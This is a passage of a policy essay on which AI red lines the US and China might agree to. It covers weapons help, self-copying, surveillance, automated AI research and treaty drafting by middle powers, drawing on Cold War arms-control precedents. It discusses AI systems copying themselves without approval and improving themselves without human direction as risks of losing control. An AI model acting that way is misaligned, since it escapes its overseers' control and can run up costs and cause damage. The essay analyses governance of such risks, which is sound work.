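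Requiring companies to prevent their models from helping weapon-makers would constrain them in a way that a ban on deliberate help would not. The knowledge a model needs to assist a vaccine laboratory overlaps with what a weapon-maker needs, so filters that stop the weapon-maker sometimes stop the laboratory too. The duty would be hardest on developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with the weights can remove the filters. Several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Brookings lists the treatment of these open models among the questions that the US–China talks still have to settle, and this may be where a red line on weapons would start to require real concessions.

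A rule that AI systems may not copy themselves without approval would ban something no company wants, because an uncontrolled copy runs up costs and may do damage. The IDAIS scientists went further and wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself this way. A model that can write software, rent computers and move files has most of the skills needed to copy itself, and companies sell those skills. Strictly applied, the scientists' wording would require developers to remove some of those skills or build very reliable barriers around every system. The Seabed Treaty similarly banned empty launchers as well as missiles, but the superpowers gave up little because they had no launchers on the seabed.

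Mass surveillance differs because governments plainly want it. In 2021, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance. China was one of them, and it kept one of the world's largest networks of face-recognition cameras. The United States was not a member at the time, and its agencies buy commercial data about large numbers of people. The recommendation was not binding and did not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". A text can therefore avoid the charge of banning only what nobody wants and still change very little.

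### A limit on automated AI research

The charge would fail most clearly for a serious limit on AI research done by AI systems. Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and developers are already moving toward it because doing so speeds up their work.

Some of the clearest evidence is in the letter that the AI Security Institute sent Burnham on 29 November. According to Faisal, it said companies were already using AI to develop new models. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic reported that AI was leading part of its work. OpenAI presumably devotes so much computing to its agents because it expects to gain from them. There is less public evidence about Chinese developers.

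If AI help had doubled a developer's pace and a treaty then banned that help, the progress the developer had been making in one year would take about two. No joint draft required a comparable sacrifice from the United States, and only the biological convention required one from the Soviet Union.

But such a severe limit is unlikely, and the wording could easily leave it with little effect. Most proposals would ban only research that AI does without human direction, and a developer can gain a great deal from AI that people direct. Suppose a company has 200 researchers and its AI systems run 10,000 experiments a week. If human direction meant that a person had to approve each experiment, every researcher would have to read about ten proposals each working day, and the company would slow down considerably. If it meant only that someone had to approve the general research programme, one signature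 in January might cover half a million experiments by December, and the company would not slow down much.

Governments would also find this line the hardest to agree on. Downs and his colleagues would expect it to need strong enforcement, because a developer that cheated for a year might gain a lasting lead. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but only the company's own files record who chose an experiment. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that he thought would constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is weak evidence that China would accept such a limit, because the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader. The Soviet Union was in that position when it proposed to clear the seabed of American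 microphones.

### Mexico's test on an invented clause

Mexico attacked the environmental convention in 1976 by rewriting its ban as a permission, and the same exercise is useful for AI. Here is an invented clause that a drafter might write:

> No party shall permit an AI system to train its successor without human approval, where the training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

An operation is one arithmetical step, and 10²⁶ of them, or a hundred trillion trillion, is a size that regulators have associated with the largest models. In Mexico's style, the clause becomes:

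> Each party may permit an AI system to train its successor without human approval, as long as the training uses no more than 10²⁶ operations.

As in 1976, the rewriting turns a gap in the rules into a right. The gap is more dangerous here because almost no older international law covers automated AI research, and because most developers are companies. In most countries, companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so their lawyers would treat 10²⁶ as the only limit that mattered. A company could also use the figure against stricter national rules, telling a parliament that a limit of 10²⁵ went beyond what the world's governments had considered necessary.

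The figure would also become less strict over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations when the treaty is signed would need a twenty-seventh of that three years later. A developer could then automate the training of an equally capable system while using less than 4 per cent of the limit. The environmental convention's understandings, which date from 1976, use a threshold of several hundred square kilometres, which does not loosen in this way.

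Mexico wanted to delete the threshold from the environmental ban in 1976, but deleting it would work less well for AI. The environmental ban didn't need a minimum size because hostile purpose already separated artificial storms from ordinary cloud seeding. Automated training has no similar marker to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, so without a threshold, a student who left a program running overnight to train and improve a tiny model would breach the treaty.

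The drafters could keep the threshold and add four sentences:

1. The parties shall count related training runs together.
2. Developers shall report any such training above 10²⁴ operations to their government, which shall inform the other parties.
3. The parties shall review both figures every year, and the figures shall lapse if the parties do not renew them.
4. This agreement sets a minimum; it does not make any other activity lawful or prevent a party from imposing stricter limits.

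The first sentence stops a developer from dividing one large run into twenty small ones, much as the American delegation in 1976 wanted to add up small floods. The second at least makes activity just below the limit visible. For the third, the drafters must also decide what happens if the figures lapse. If the ban lapsed too, any party could end it by refusing to renew the figures, so the drafters should let the lower figure take over as the limit.

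The fourth sentence answers Mexico directly. A recent model for it is the European Union's AI Act, which bans several uses of AI and specifies that these bans do not affect prohibitions in other EU law. Rewritten as a permission, the improved clause would now say roughly that a party may allow automated training below the limit if the developer reports it, no other law forbids it and the limit survives the next review. That text is much less attractive to quote in defence of a risky project.

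These additions don't define "approval", which could still mean one signature a year. Drafters would have to specify what the person approves and what information they must see first.

### Companies, speed and civilian uses

Cold War treaty drafters were mostly restricting their own governments' military programmes. Kennedy could overrule the Joint Chiefs, and Nixon could end the biological weapons programme with an announcement. A president who agreed to limit AI research would have to impose the limit on companies, usually through a new law, which they would lobby against. Arms treaties can reach private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by letting inspectors into private plants. But objections from business can defeat inspection, as they helped to do when the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

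Private developers also complicate the claim that red lines are empty. A company may support a red line it already respects because the line would hold back a competitor. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argued that people should take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but not let them become cover for entrenching American laboratories. A rule could therefore leave its main supporter's plans unchanged and still restrict others a great deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked similarly, and critics called it unequal rather than empty.

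The case for early bans is stronger for AI than it was for weapons in the 1960s because AI develops faster. The prohibition on nuclear weapons in orbit seemed unnecessary for decades before American intelligence alleged that Russia wanted one. AI capabilities change within months, so a ban on an ability that no system has may become burdensome before the signatories have ratified it. Governments would have little time to get used to the rule while it was still easy to follow. They might also be less willing to sign, since they can no longer assume that any burden will fall on their successors.

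The older technique of banning a thing by its purpose works less well for AI, which has both civilian and military uses. The biological and environmental treaties both protect peaceful activity, and this works tolerably well because few people have a peaceful need for large stocks of anthrax. A model that writes software can defend a hospital's network or attack it, and its developer may not know which customers will use it for attacks. A ban on certain uses leaves the capability in place, but banning the capability itself would also take away the civilian benefit. Nuclear launch is an exception because it has no civilian use, which helps explain why it has been the easiest red line to agree on.

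### Who should write the text

A United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance in 2024. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Those 118 countries might reasonably object if the United States and China presented them with a finished text. They could already lose out under the incident channel. If a Chinese AI system broke into a hospital network in Kenya, China might use the channel to warn the United States, but nothing in the two announcements provides for warning Kenya.

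Many developing countries also want help in building their ability to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the subject, which China had put forward. Developing countries' complaint about a text made up only of red lines would be that it set limits without improving their access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised its non-nuclear members help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. A limit on the size of AI systems with no such promise could look worse to them, particularly if the states that already had large systems kept those systems.

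Richer countries without leading AI developers have similar worries. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, because countries left out of decisions will have them made at their expense. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more middle powers are coming to share this view.

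The case for letting the leading AI powers draft the red lines is nevertheless strong. Most of the companies that would have to change are American or Chinese, so a limit on automated research that 150 other states signed would restrict almost nobody. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has had this problem from the start. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. On this view, talks limited to those two countries would be better than no talks.

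Outsiders also lack information. To set a threshold for automated research, they need to know how much of it developers do and how much it helps, but developers hold most of that evidence. García Robles had the same difficulty with biological weapons in 1971. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which might help their negotiators more than an extra seat at the talks, provided the institute can share what companies tell it.

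The United States and China would need to take part, but other countries could write the first draft. Mexico and its neighbours wrote the Treaty of Tlatelolco and then asked the nuclear powers to accept a protocol. Middle powers could do something similar for data centres on their own territory, and some have more to bargain with than the nonaligned states had in Geneva. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies make the chips. Using that position would be risky for countries that depend on American protection, so they seem more likely to delay a bad text than to get a good one adopted.

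Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" between the two sides (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). It is not entirely neutral, since it is an American ally and Google DeepMind is based in London. By publishing standards for discussion rather than a finished draft, it gives other governments more influence. But Britain was in a similar position in 1969, when it drafted a treaty that would have banned the use of biological weapons, and the superpowers left that ban out of their joint text two years later. The parts of the Manchester Compact most likely to be dropped in the same way are independent checks on developers and any real limit on automated research, because they would burden the leading companies most.
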